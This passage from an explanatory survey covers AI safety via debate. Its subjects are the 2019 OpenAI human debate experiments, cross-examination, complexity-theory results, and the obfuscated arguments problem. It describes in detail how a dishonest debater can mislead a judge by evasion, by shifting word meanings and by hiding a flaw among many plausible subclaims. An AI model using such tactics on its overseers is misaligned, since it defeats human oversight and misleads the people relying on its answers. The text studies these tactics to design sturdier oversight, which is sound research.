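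But any assumption about what is hard to find depends on the debaters' abilities, which training improves. Demski says working through the argument somewhat lowered his confidence in debate, partly because it would be difficult to become confident in assumptions like this.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how easily a debater can sway a judge without having the better case. AI systems debated who committed the crime in four detective stories, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side's arguments used a manipulative style, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether the side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

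Manipulations with an effect of that size are far from a convincing answer to everything. The effect also comes from debates that Liu and colleagues had screened to keep only manipulated versions that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. But AI systems following written instructions produced these manipulations, and a debater trained for a long time to win might find better ones.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, show that a judge can sometimes pick the right side even when neither side runs out of arguments. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went with higher or lower economic productivity. Two economists on opposite sides must each give four supporting cases. Both can always do so, so the politician learns nothing from the four cases alone.

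But suppose there are 40 relevant cases, 32 on one side and 8 on the other. The first economist can choose four cases in 35,960 ways and the second in only 70. The politician can use this difference by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as one for countries with seven-letter names. The preference has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more cases is more likely to be able to satisfy it.

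A more systematic rule puts every possible set of four cases for each economist into a single random ranking, and the economist who presents the higher-ranked set wins. The wrong economist has only 70 of the 36,030 available sets and wins only if one of them ranks highest, which happens about 0.2% of the time. Heckett and Conitzer prove that when each economist knows what the other could say, a better rule picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

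This doesn't contradict Shah's result, which applies when nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Here the number of available arguments distinguishes them. But the politician checks every case, and an economist who cites one that doesn't support their side loses immediately. A judge who can't recognise false defeaters can't make that check, so the rule would reward whichever side had the larger number of convincing arguments, including lies. One of Demski's commenters suspected there may be fewer truths than lies, in which case the rule would usually pick the liar.

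## Evasive answers and shifting meanings

In debates between people that a team at OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, dishonest debaters often did well without responding to their opponents' arguments. They dodged questions, or they used a word in one sense to defend one step and in another sense to defend the next. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes these debates and the rules the team added to deal with the problem.

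### Physics puzzles with a lying expert

Researchers now train AI models through debate, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes, but the 2019 team used people in place of AI systems. An honest debater defended the correct answer to a question against an opponent who defended a clearly worse one. Both understood the subject much better than the judge, who had to work out which answer was correct.

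The team settled on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky puzzles that need little calculation. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. A useful question had to confuse attentive judges, and the debaters had to know the answer and be able to explain it. A question about slinkies failed this test because the debaters couldn't easily find a convincing explanation of the toy's behavior, even though videos showed it clearly.

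At first the debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and the team planned to show the transcripts to workers hired online. The team worried that these workers would rush, so it switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. The debates still didn't work reliably.

Barnes and colleagues then set a target for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes of reading and deciding. They wanted honesty to have a large and systematic advantage, as it does in the theory. A high target was also quicker to test than a small improvement over what judges could do without a debate. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes how the team later screened its judges. Judges had to answer five out of five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics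 question wrong, so that the puzzles would still be hard for them.

### Dodging the question

In one free-text debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then added an unrelated question. According to Barnes and colleagues, the dishonest debater understood and was stalling. Debaters also ignored questions or called them too vague to answer. Judges had trouble keeping track of which objections still needed an answer, and in many debates, each side ended up repeating its most attractive point.

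Evasion can't work in the jar game. When Bob challenges the count of 21, Alice has to split that group of jars and can't talk about the other four instead. Free-text debate has no such rule. Requiring an answer to every question would again let the questioner ask "why?" forever, so the team needed another way to hold a debater to one point.

Dishonest debaters could also mislead by breaking a problem down in the wrong way, then making claims that were each true but together pointed to the wrong answer. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack this approach than when they presented a case of their own.

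*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about a later research programme, describes a different response to evasion. The debaters and the judge talk freely, but the judge stays at 50–50 unless someone gives a fully satisfactory reason to believe one answer. This rule stops a debater from winning by sounding more cooperative or answering more points. But a debater who expects to lose would still prefer a 50–50 verdict, and might get one by being evasive.

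### The rules for a round

Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with rounds, each about a single claim and an objection to it:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. Each argument has two to four supporting claims, and the whole argument must fit in 250 characters.
2. Both then write objections to the other's argument, again at the same time and within 250 characters. They may object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.
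3. Each debater concedes or contests each objection. A conceded objection becomes part of the argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

The debate stops when nobody contests an objection or when it reaches a fixed number of rounds. The judge then decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it. The judge may read earlier rounds, but only to understand the last one.

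For example, if a debater gives a false count of the primes in a range, the debaters narrow the range each round, as in the 2018 proposal, until the judge can count the primes left in it.

This structure, which the team calls recursion, makes it much harder to change the subject, because the whole debate depends on the contested point. Because both sides write at the same time, neither can set the framework first or get the last word. The length limit keeps the transcript short enough to judge in ten minutes, and the limit on rounds ensures that the debate ends.

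The rules didn't specify who chooses which contested objection to pursue. In its tests, the team let the dishonest debater choose, so that the honest side would have to win under unfavourable conditions. If one of the two debaters were instead picked at random each time, the dishonest one could keep choosing the same question, and the debate might never reach a point that the judge could settle. Barnes and Christiano therefore deduct a small part of a debater's score for choosing. If neither debater will accept the deduction, the debate ends.

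They also closed a loophole in the rule about pursuing one claim. If a dishonest argument consists of true claims that don't support its conclusion, the honest debater has no false claim to pursue. Each argument therefore includes an extra question about which answer is better given everything said in the round. The honest debater can contest that question and explain why the true claims are misleading.

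Claims about probability caused a different problem. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the statement is true, the dishonest debater looks better for having given it the higher probability, so a rule that only counts wins favours exaggeration 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a score that measures how strongly the outcome favours one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, when the statement is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3, when it is false. The exaggerator loses about 0.09 on average, so a debater who wants the highest average score should say 98%.

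### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. If the judge catches a debater lying, that debater therefore loses, and the judge can accept anything both debaters agree on. Looking for a lie is often much easier than weighing two long arguments.

The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect best play. If an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best strategy no matter how the judge handles a debate between two liars.

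It may matter during training, when both debaters might still be lying. If the judge's decisions favour only complete honesty, a debater who lies a little less may get no reward for it. A reader of the write-up suggested that the more blatant liar would usually be the first to make a mistake that could be caught, so the debater who lied less would be rewarded. The reader added that this depends on how severely judges punish lies about irrelevant points.

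The team was also unsure what the judge should infer from a concession. They told the judge to assume that a conceded objection would more likely than not have succeeded. But an honest debater who would win 90% of the time after conceding an objection and 80% of the time after contesting it does better to concede, even though the objection would probably have failed. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure that their instruction was wrong, but they hadn't found a correct one.

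### A claim with two meanings

The new rules made the exact meaning of each claim more important, but debaters often couldn't state it in 250 characters. Dishonest debaters exploited this with a two-step argument: X is true, and if X is true then Y is true. X has one reading that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. The debater uses the true reading when somebody attacks X, and the false one when somebody attacks the step from X to Y. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the "motte and bailey" fallacy, in which a speaker makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

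The main example is an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. An object's displacement is the amount of water it pushes aside. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and air weighs almost nothing, so the displacement hardly changes when the air escapes.

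Say the ice weighs as much as 90 litres of water. At first, 70 litres of ice and 20 litres of air are below the waterline. After the air escapes, water fills the hole, the iceberg sinks lower, and 90 litres of ice are below the waterline.

| What "the iceberg's displacement" covers | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water rise? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice only | Yes, from 70 to 90 litres | Not if the ice only takes the place of the air |
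| The ice and the air | No, it stays at 90 litres | Yes |

The dishonest debater says it meant the ice if the honest debater denies that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air if the honest debater denies that the water will spill. Either way, the next round is about a step that the dishonest debater can defend, and the judge may not notice that the other step needed a different meaning. A dishonest debater who can find a suitable X for any false claim can survive every challenge, so the move would be degenerate under these rules.

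The honest debater can try to explain the switch to the judge, but the explanation has to fit in a few words and refer back to an earlier round. Barnes and colleagues found that this didn't work reliably, even though volume and displacement are fairly easy ideas. The judge also can't rule against every debater who says something ambiguous, because honest debaters will inevitably do it too.

If a concept has only two readings, the honest debater can ask which one their opponent means. But some concepts have so many readings that the judge doesn't have time to read a full explanation. The dishonest debater can then give a clarification that still leaves at least two readings open, and choose between them later.

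### Objecting to ambiguity

Ambiguity can also be an honest mistake. In *Ambiguity in a dialectical perspective*, the philosopher van Laar uses a Dutch court case about a man who had drunk beer and whose licence had been suspended by a judge. The man wanted to move his car somewhere safer, so he walked beside it and pushed it with the engine running. Van Laar imagines the man's lawyer arguing that he didn't drive, and that the court could convict him only if he had. He didn't drive in the ordinary sense of the word, but he did in the wider sense that the law uses. The lawyer may sincerely believe that the law uses the ordinary sense.

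Speakers can't always predict which meanings a listener will see in their words, so van Laar thinks it would be unreasonable to exclude all ambiguous statements. He compares them to a bad tackle in football, which is an offence but still part of the game. Reusing a sentence after the opponent has objected to its ambiguity is more like putting a second ball on the pitch.

Under van Laar's procedure, an opponent who objects that a sentence is ambiguous must list its possible meanings in clearer words. If the list doesn't fit the language, the opponent withdraws the objection. Otherwise, the speaker must restate the argument in clearer sentences. To keep this from going on forever, van Laar doesn't let opponents object that their own suggested wordings are ambiguous.

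An opponent may also make the stronger charge of equivocation, claiming to be able to win whichever meaning the speaker chooses. If the speaker clarifies the argument and then wins, the opponent has to withdraw the charge. This discourages false accusations, but the procedure needs a way to check the list of meanings, and Van Laar imagines a machine that does this. The list must also be short enough to write down, and Barnes and colleagues were worried about cases where no such list exists.

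### Questioning a copy

Barnes and colleagues' solution is cross-examination, an idea inspired by a conversation with Chelsea Voss. AI systems make it possible because, unlike a person, a program can be in the same state twice. In the iceberg debate it works like this:

1. The dishonest debater says that the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The system saves a copy of the debater as it is at that moment.
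2. Before deciding which step to attack, the honest debater asks the copy whether "displacement" covers the ice only or the ice and the air. The question and the answer may each have up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers without knowing what has happened since it wrote the claim, or which step the honest debater will attack.
4. The honest debater attacks the step that the answer makes false, and can quote the answer to the judge.

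If the copy answers "the ice only", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that the water spills over, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean more water pushed aside in total. If it answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the dishonest debater later switches to the other meaning, the judge can compare the new statement with the quoted answer and find evidence of a lie.

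Most of the questioning happens outside the main debate, so it doesn't use up the judge's time. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to show.

The copy might still be evasive, for example by saying that a claim is neither true nor false because the question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues think the dishonest debater then shouldn't be able to rely on that claim, because the honest debater can show the judge the evasive answer. They hope rephrasing the question will deal with most refusals, but accept that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

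A debater may ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. This makes it hard to lie by answering at random, since a copy that gives each of two answers half the time has a 0.2% chance of giving the same answer ten times in a row. But the rule also puts honest debaters at risk. If an honest copy misspeaks 5% of the time, the chance of at least one bad answer in ten is about 40%, and a dishonest opponent could show the judge only that one. Showing all ten answers would be fairer, but it would take more of the judge's ten minutes.

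### From PSPACE to NEXP

In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle harder questions than ordinary debate can. Ordinary debate between perfect players can decide every problem in PSPACE but nothing beyond it. A computer could find the winner by trying every possible continuation of a debate in turn, erasing each one before starting the next. It would need little more memory than one transcript takes up, and the transcript has to be short enough for the judge to read.

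NEXP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and complexity theorists believe it contains much more. For a problem of size n = 100, the proof might have 2¹⁰⁰ entries, too many to write out.

Suppose Alice makes a false claim about how a computation of 2ⁿ steps ends. The record is a table with one row per step, and even one row is too long for the judge to read. In the jar game, Bob could find the wrong half because Alice had to state an exact number for each half. Here she can give only a vague description of the middle row, and a huge number of exact rows may fit it.

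Bob can handle the first split. If Alice's start and end are fixed, exactly one middle row follows from the start, and a different one leads to her false ending. Bob asks her for one bit (a 0 or 1) where those rows differ, and uses her answer to choose which half to challenge. After another split, the rows at both ends of the disputed section may also be vague. Many versions of the middle row may fit some version of the start, and many may fit some version of the end, but none fits both. Bob then can't find which half contains the error with any practical number of questions.

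Cross-examination lets him question a copy of Alice saved at the beginning. He might ask for the 12th bit of row 5,000. The copy doesn't know which part of the table the debate has reached, so it can't adjust its answer to protect that part. If its most frequent answer to each question stays the same, those answers together form a complete table that Alice fixed before the debate began.

In this idealised setting, Bob knows what the copy would say to every question. Since Alice's ending is false, her table must contain an error, and Bob chooses halves until the debate reaches two neighbouring rows that don't fit together. Each step of the computation involves only a few bits, so the judge can read the relevant part of both rows. If Alice states the same bits as in her table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes one, Bob asks the original copy for that bit several times and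 shows the judge an answer that contradicts her.

The same method works when the table is an enormous proof that Alice has devised. She never has to write it out, but the copy's answers commit her to every entry, and the judge has to check only one small part.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that cross-examination has a similar advantage for computations small enough for the debaters to write out the entire record. Without cross-examination, the judge's workload in their protocol grows with the memory the computation uses. With it, one debater writes out the record, the other points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks only that part. The workload then depends mainly on the length of a single question that needs human judgement.

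*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* uses results like these to compare ways of supervising AI, and ranks debate with cross-examination above ordinary debate. But the comparison assumes that the person knows the AI system is playing optimally. It is based on the answers such a person could trust, and these may include many that the person could never check.

One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems this hard, so a safety argument about optimal players doesn't apply to any system we could train. Another replied that it is still useful to know what happens under optimal play, just as people trust a learning algorithm more if it provably reaches the best strategy given unlimited resources. The reply is reasonable as far as the rules are concerned, because the NEXP result shows that shifting meanings no longer protect a lie when both debaters are perfect,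 though it doesn't show that a real Bob could find the bad row in Alice's table.

### Cross-examination between people

The team couldn't copy its human debaters, so it looked for rules with a similar effect. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer in cross-examination may take the debate back to the round where the disputed statement appeared. The opponent confirms what the statement meant, and they replay the debate from there. If neither debater goes back, both could predict every answer they wanted to use, which is as good as fixing the answers in advance.

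But the rule that prevents shifting meanings also lets a losing debater avoid defeat. The debater can claim to be surprised by an answer, go back, and do the same again whenever they are about to lose. The debate then never ends, as when Bob keeps repeating his challenges in the logic games. Unlimited backtracking is therefore a degenerate move type if players are willing to abuse it.

Barnes and colleagues rely on good faith to prevent this. They also ask the debaters to tell each other as much as possible about what they mean, so that surprises are rare. They think good faith is acceptable because the human version is only a substitute for copying an AI system, and they don't propose relying on good faith when training AI debaters. Relying on it is sensible in an experiment on whether fixed meanings help honest debaters, but such an experiment can't show how well the rule would work against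 a debater who will do anything to avoid losing.

Another version uses teams of two and depends less on good faith. If Bob suspects that Alice has changed her meaning, her teammate reads the debate only up to the disputed statement, plus any notes Alice made, and then answers the same question Alice did. Bob's teammate reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which one came from Alice's teammate. A correct guess wins the debate for Bob's team. If Alice has been adjusting her meaning to suit her position, the two answers should look different. The rule also rewards her for writing clear notes at the start.

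Barnes and colleagues hadn't tested this version, and a reader found a serious problem with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team whose chance of winning has fallen below 50% should make an accusation even if it suspects nothing and a wrong guess loses the debate.

One reader proposed allowing only yes-or-no questions and making a team lose automatically if its two members answer differently. But then Bob could ask an obscure, irrelevant question on which two honest people might easily disagree. Another reader pointed out that Alice and her teammate could answer "yes" to everything. That wouldn't always work, since Bob could ask a question to which "yes" helps his own case.

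### Copies that must agree in secret

The copies of an AI debater must not be able to communicate, or the later Alice could tell the earlier one which meaning she needs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this is easy to arrange with a language model, because researchers can ask the same model the question after removing the earlier messages of the debate from its input.

The NEXP argument also needs each debater to know what the other knows, which is harder to achieve. Barnes and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that the debaters are copies of each other. A reader objected that two copies of the same person, racing to solve different puzzles, would each concentrate on their own puzzle and know little about the other's. One respondent said the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their learned settings, for example by consulting a single model twice,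 but acknowledged that such details were uncertain.

Training might also be unstable, because a dishonest debater does best when its copies agree but its opponent, which is also a copy, can't predict what they will say. Barnes and colleagues compare this to two teams of two playing rock-paper-scissors. All four players are copies, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents will predict this and play paper. If its members choose at random, they match only a third of the time. Barnes and colleagues think a game with this structure has no equilibrium, so training might keep changing the debaters' strategies without settling on one. Honest copies should agree more easily, because they can all tell the truth.

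A newer protocol called prover–estimator debate omits counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as a related open problem whether researchers could restore them, and perhaps add cross-examination, without losing the protocol's advantages.

Cross-examination also can't extract information that a copy doesn't have. If an argument is obfuscated, the copies might answer every question consistently, and the honest debater still couldn't identify which step to attack. Barnes and colleagues were already worried about obfuscated arguments in 2019.

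## Arguments too large for the opponent to check

Cross-examination can pin down what Alice's claims mean, but Bob still has to find the false one. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often make the false claim practically impossible to find. Alice splits an easy question into many plausible subclaims, at least one of them false, so that neither she nor Bob can tell which. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution.

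### An easy question with hard parts

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A widely used kind of encryption depends on the difficulty of factoring such numbers. Checking whether a number this large is prime is much easier, because a quick test can show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. She picks a number X and makes two subclaims: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. Both debaters can run the quick test for primality, so both know that at least one subclaim is false, but Bob doesn't know which to challenge. To beat Alice reliably, he would have to be able to break the encryption, because if he could always tell which subclaim was false, he could follow it through about two thousand further splits until only one number was left, and that number would be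 a factor.

In the jar game, Bob could pick out the wrong count because he knew what was in every jar, but here he knows only that the total is wrong. If the rules let an argument stand unless the opponent shows a flaw in it, Alice's false claim almost always wins.

Irving and colleagues avoid this problem in their 2018 theorem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob could then factor the number. He could also win Irving and colleagues' example debate about how many primes there are below 2ⁿ, where he has to know which half of the range Alice has miscounted. If n is 1,000, no existing computer could count the primes in either half.

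Splitting a claim into parts is therefore not a degenerate move between perfect players. It becomes one if "best play" means the best play the debaters can compute and Alice can find a suitable split for any claim she has to defend. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that debate might fail when the best play is too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language can often create such situations on purpose.

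### How to hide a flaw

Barnes and Christiano show how to do this in formal logic. Let F be the false claim Alice has to defend. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater knows, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims both "A" and "if A then F".

Exactly one of these two claims is false. If A is true, the second is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, since formal logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever its first half is false. Alice is using A as a lemma. Lemmas built from ordinary connectives did no harm in the logic games because Bob could accept or refuse them, whichever suited him. He has the same choice here, but he has to guess which claim is false.

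Alice can defend each claim in the same way. To defend A, she picks another even-odds statement B and claims "if B then A" and "if (if B then A) then A". If A is true, both are true. If A is false, one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Once she does the same for "if A then F", she has four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every further level doubles the number of claims without adding another false one.

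| Levels of splitting | Claims at the bottom | Chance that one random challenge finds the false claim | Claims to check for a 90% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 29 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 922 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001% | 943,719 |

This happens faster when each claim is split into more parts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, consider an argument that splits each claim into q subclaims. If nobody can do better than guess, any one subclaim has a 1/q chance of being the false one after the first round, and at most a 1/q² chance after the second. With ten subclaims per split, that is at most 1% after two rounds.

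A judge can't fix this by checking more claims. As the last column of the table shows, the judge would have to read nearly the whole argument, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The 2019 rules make matters worse for Bob, because he would keep taking the penalty for choosing where the debate goes next without ever finding a mistake.

In ordinary language, A can't be just any statement that is 50% likely to be true, because a judge would balk at "if this coin landed heads, the water will spill over". Barnes and Christiano therefore advise the dishonest debater to pick a subclaim related to the question that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After many repetitions, the debater either happens to be defending something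 true or has many false claims to assume, which make it easy to defend another false claim.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano wrote arguments of this kind for the physics puzzles in the OpenAI debates, including the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each argument was a tree with the wrong answer at the top and the supporting subclaims on branches below it. They saw no easy way to find the flaw without looking at every claim, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. One reader noticed that in the ball example, the honest debater had given the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

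Honest arguments were long too. The ones Barnes and Christiano drew up for comparison had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the tree filled in. At the bottom of the tree, the two debaters hardly disagreed. The largest gap was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask. In another iceberg puzzle, they expected the honest debater to lose if the debate ended on one particular claim.

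The judge needs to be very confident in each claim because small doubts add up over a long argument. If an argument has 30 claims that must all be true, and mistakes in them are independent, each claim has to be about 99.6% certain for the conclusion to be 90% certain. An expert can often be 90% sure of an answer without being able to write down 30 statements that a layperson could check with 99.6% certainty.

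Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues write that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the human debates, and suggest that debaters are likely to drift towards it in some settings. Barnes was more cautious in an interview with Filan (2021), saying that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect by experiment. The team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and judged that a debater could get good at the tactic with practice. Its value was less clear in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater could also dodge questions or use ambiguous words.

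Barnes returned to the subject in the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. Barnes wrote that the honest debaters might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Barnes also thought it plausible that the recipe for hiding a flaw doesn't work for every claim, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. Irving replied that later experiments had been too underpowered to detect the problem. The factoring example proves that obfuscated arguments exist, but the human debates give only a rough idea of how widely a dishonest debater could use them.

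### Rejecting suspicious arguments

A judge could refuse to accept any argument that the opponent calls flawed, even if the opponent can't find the flaw. This would stop Alice from winning with RSA-2048. Barnes pointed out in 2025 that a judge can always get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

But the same rule lets a dishonest Bob defeat true claims. Suppose Alice says, correctly, that RSA-2048 isn't prime. She runs the quick test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Bob replies that her proof contains a mistake, though he can't say where. If the judge has to reject the argument, Alice loses, as she would with any other long argument. Like the unlimited "why?" in the jar game, an objection that doesn't identify a flaw requires no knowledge of the subject.

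In both debates the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it very probably has no mistakes, and another who says it probably has a mistake somewhere. A step the judge checks is always correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the obfuscated one.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge. Finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring RSA-2048, so Alice can argue that Bob would have found one if it existed. The problem is more serious when the honest debater can't give the judge such a reason. Barnes told Filan that a long argument about mechanics might look fishy to someone who knows that arguments about energy are usually simpler. In quantum physics, Barnes would have had no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Physicists develop a sense of what looks right by solving many problems, and they may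 not be able to justify it step by step to a judge without that experience.

The judge could also look for arguments that don't match how the debater reached the conclusion. But honest experts take shortcuts that a layperson can't follow, so they too have to give the judge a different argument from the one that convinced them.

AI systems may have this difficulty with much of what they know. A model may trust a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. To defend the rule in a debate, the model could state how well it did on each half of the training data and invite the opponent to challenge either figure. But Barnes thinks it unreasonable to expect debaters to remember such figures, so the opponent wouldn't know which to challenge, and an honest claim about experience would look much like an obfuscated argument.

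Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a large argument only if challenging it at random would expose its flaws. The argument must therefore be either fairly small or one whose conclusion holds unless it contains many mistakes. This means that debate between debaters limited to polynomial time can solve only problems in the class MA, where a judge can check a proof of manageable length with a small chance of error. The hope had been to reach PSPACE, or NEXP with cross-examination.

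*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to show that Alice is bluffing. Bob multiplies two primes of his own choosing and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently says no when there is one, he can show the judge the factor. If she says she doesn't know, the judge has a reason to doubt her similar claims about RSA-2048. This works only if Alice can't tell Bob's question from a real one, and for some problems, making up a question with a known answer is as hard as solving a real one. A reader asked what would stop Alice from saying "I don't know". The reply was that this answer counts against her only if the two questions are about equally hard, and that nobody yet knew how to state this condition usefully.

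### Writing out the whole argument

Another reader asked Barnes and Christiano why the debaters couldn't write out their arguments in full at the start, in language the judge understands, and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write out. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved what this approach can achieve with their cross-examination protocol. Alice writes out every step, Bob points to one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Where a step needs human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, Alice predicts what a person would say.

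Alice can no longer rely on a subclaim that nobody can settle, because she has to show all the working behind it. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by checking the steps in order. To argue that RSA-2048 is prime, Alice might have to show that each possible factor fails to divide it, which she couldn't finish writing down in the lifetime of the universe. To argue, correctly, that it isn't prime, she only has to show the working of the quick primality test.

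If the full argument has T steps, the honest debater needs computing time proportional to about T log T, not much more than it takes to produce the argument. The judge needs at most one human judgement, however large T is. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The method is "doubly efficient" because it is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge.

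These figures assume that people always give the same answer to the same question. When they don't, Alice has to predict probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and wants to leave out studies with clear flaws. Alice might predict that 75% of people would call one study flawed. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

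Small errors in many such predictions could add up to a wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if none of these probabilities changes by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer changes by less than K points. They prove that the judge then accepts a true claim at least 60% of the time and a false one at most 40% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes a wrong verdict less likely.

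The number of human judgements still doesn't depend directly on T, but it grows with the square of K. When human judgement is noisy, even with K = 1, the constants in the written proof mean the judge would need about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. A tighter proof could probably reduce this number.

The main drawback is having to write out the whole argument. If an AI system has written a complicated software change, it would have to explain how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues call this a significant sacrifice compared with a debate that explains only the disputed part. Writing out the whole argument may be impractical when an AI system has learned a shortcut from its training data and a justification that people could check would be as long as the data.

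Returning to a debate that splits the argument into parts would save a lot of work. Suppose an argument has 1,000 large steps, and each takes 1,000 small steps to explain to a person. The full argument has a million small steps, but if Alice lists the large steps and explains only the one Bob challenges, she writes 2,000 steps. However, if neither debater can tell which large step is wrong, Bob must again guess which one to challenge, and he can be sure of finding the mistake only by going through all million small steps. Prover–estimator debate is a later attempt to keep most of this saving without letting obfuscated arguments win.

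Doubly-efficient debate also relies on debaters predicting human judgements very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may not be able to do this. They also leave open what happens if people consistently answer some questions wrongly. A dishonest Alice could exploit those errors by basing her argument on such questions.

### How little the judge has to read

The judge reads very little in doubly-efficient debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little is enough by counting the bits (0s and 1s) the judge must read, in the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict when the honest side plays perfectly.

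Their basic protocol concerns a computation by a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output she got wrong. The judge reads Bob's number, then Alice's output for that gate and its two input bits. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. With 1,048,576 gates, that is 20 bits to identify the gate and 3 more to check it.

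The same trick reduces how much the judge has to read in other debates. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out every step the judge would take to read the transcript and reach a verdict, and Bob points to a mistake in those steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues use this to prove that whenever a debate of polynomial length can settle a class of questions, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the question.

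The judge can't do much better than that. The value of each bit the judge reads, 0 or 1, can determine where the judge looks next, so a judge who reads 19 bits can reach at most 524,287 different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must look at each of those bits in some debate, and therefore needs to read at least 20 bits per debate. Letting the judge choose places at random and give a wrong verdict up to a third of the time could lower that minimum by only about three bits.

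For a million-bit question, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues prove that the judge needs to read at most 43 bits of the debate if the judge's procedure needs a circuit with n² gates. This bound keeps rising for larger circuits, so their statement that the judge needs only around 20 bits, however complex the problem, is a little too generous. Even so, 43 bits is a tiny part of the debate. A human judge would have to read more in practice, because a step written in English takes many more than three bits.

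These results don't solve the obfuscated arguments problem, because they again give the debaters unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues leave open whether the judge could still read so little if the debaters' computing power were limited. Bob needs only 20 bits to tell the judge which of a million steps is wrong, but with limited computing power he may not be able to find that step.

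## Ruling out valid but fragile arguments

An argument is fragile if a few mistakes in it would reverse its conclusion. A proof with a thousand steps is fragile because one bad step can ruin it, while a survey of a thousand people usually isn't. Obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, depend on fragility. Alice needs only one false subclaim among many, so Bob has little chance of finding it. Two recent protocols remove the incentive to make fragile arguments or forbid them. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, but honest debaters can no longer use some valid arguments.

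### Prover–estimator debate

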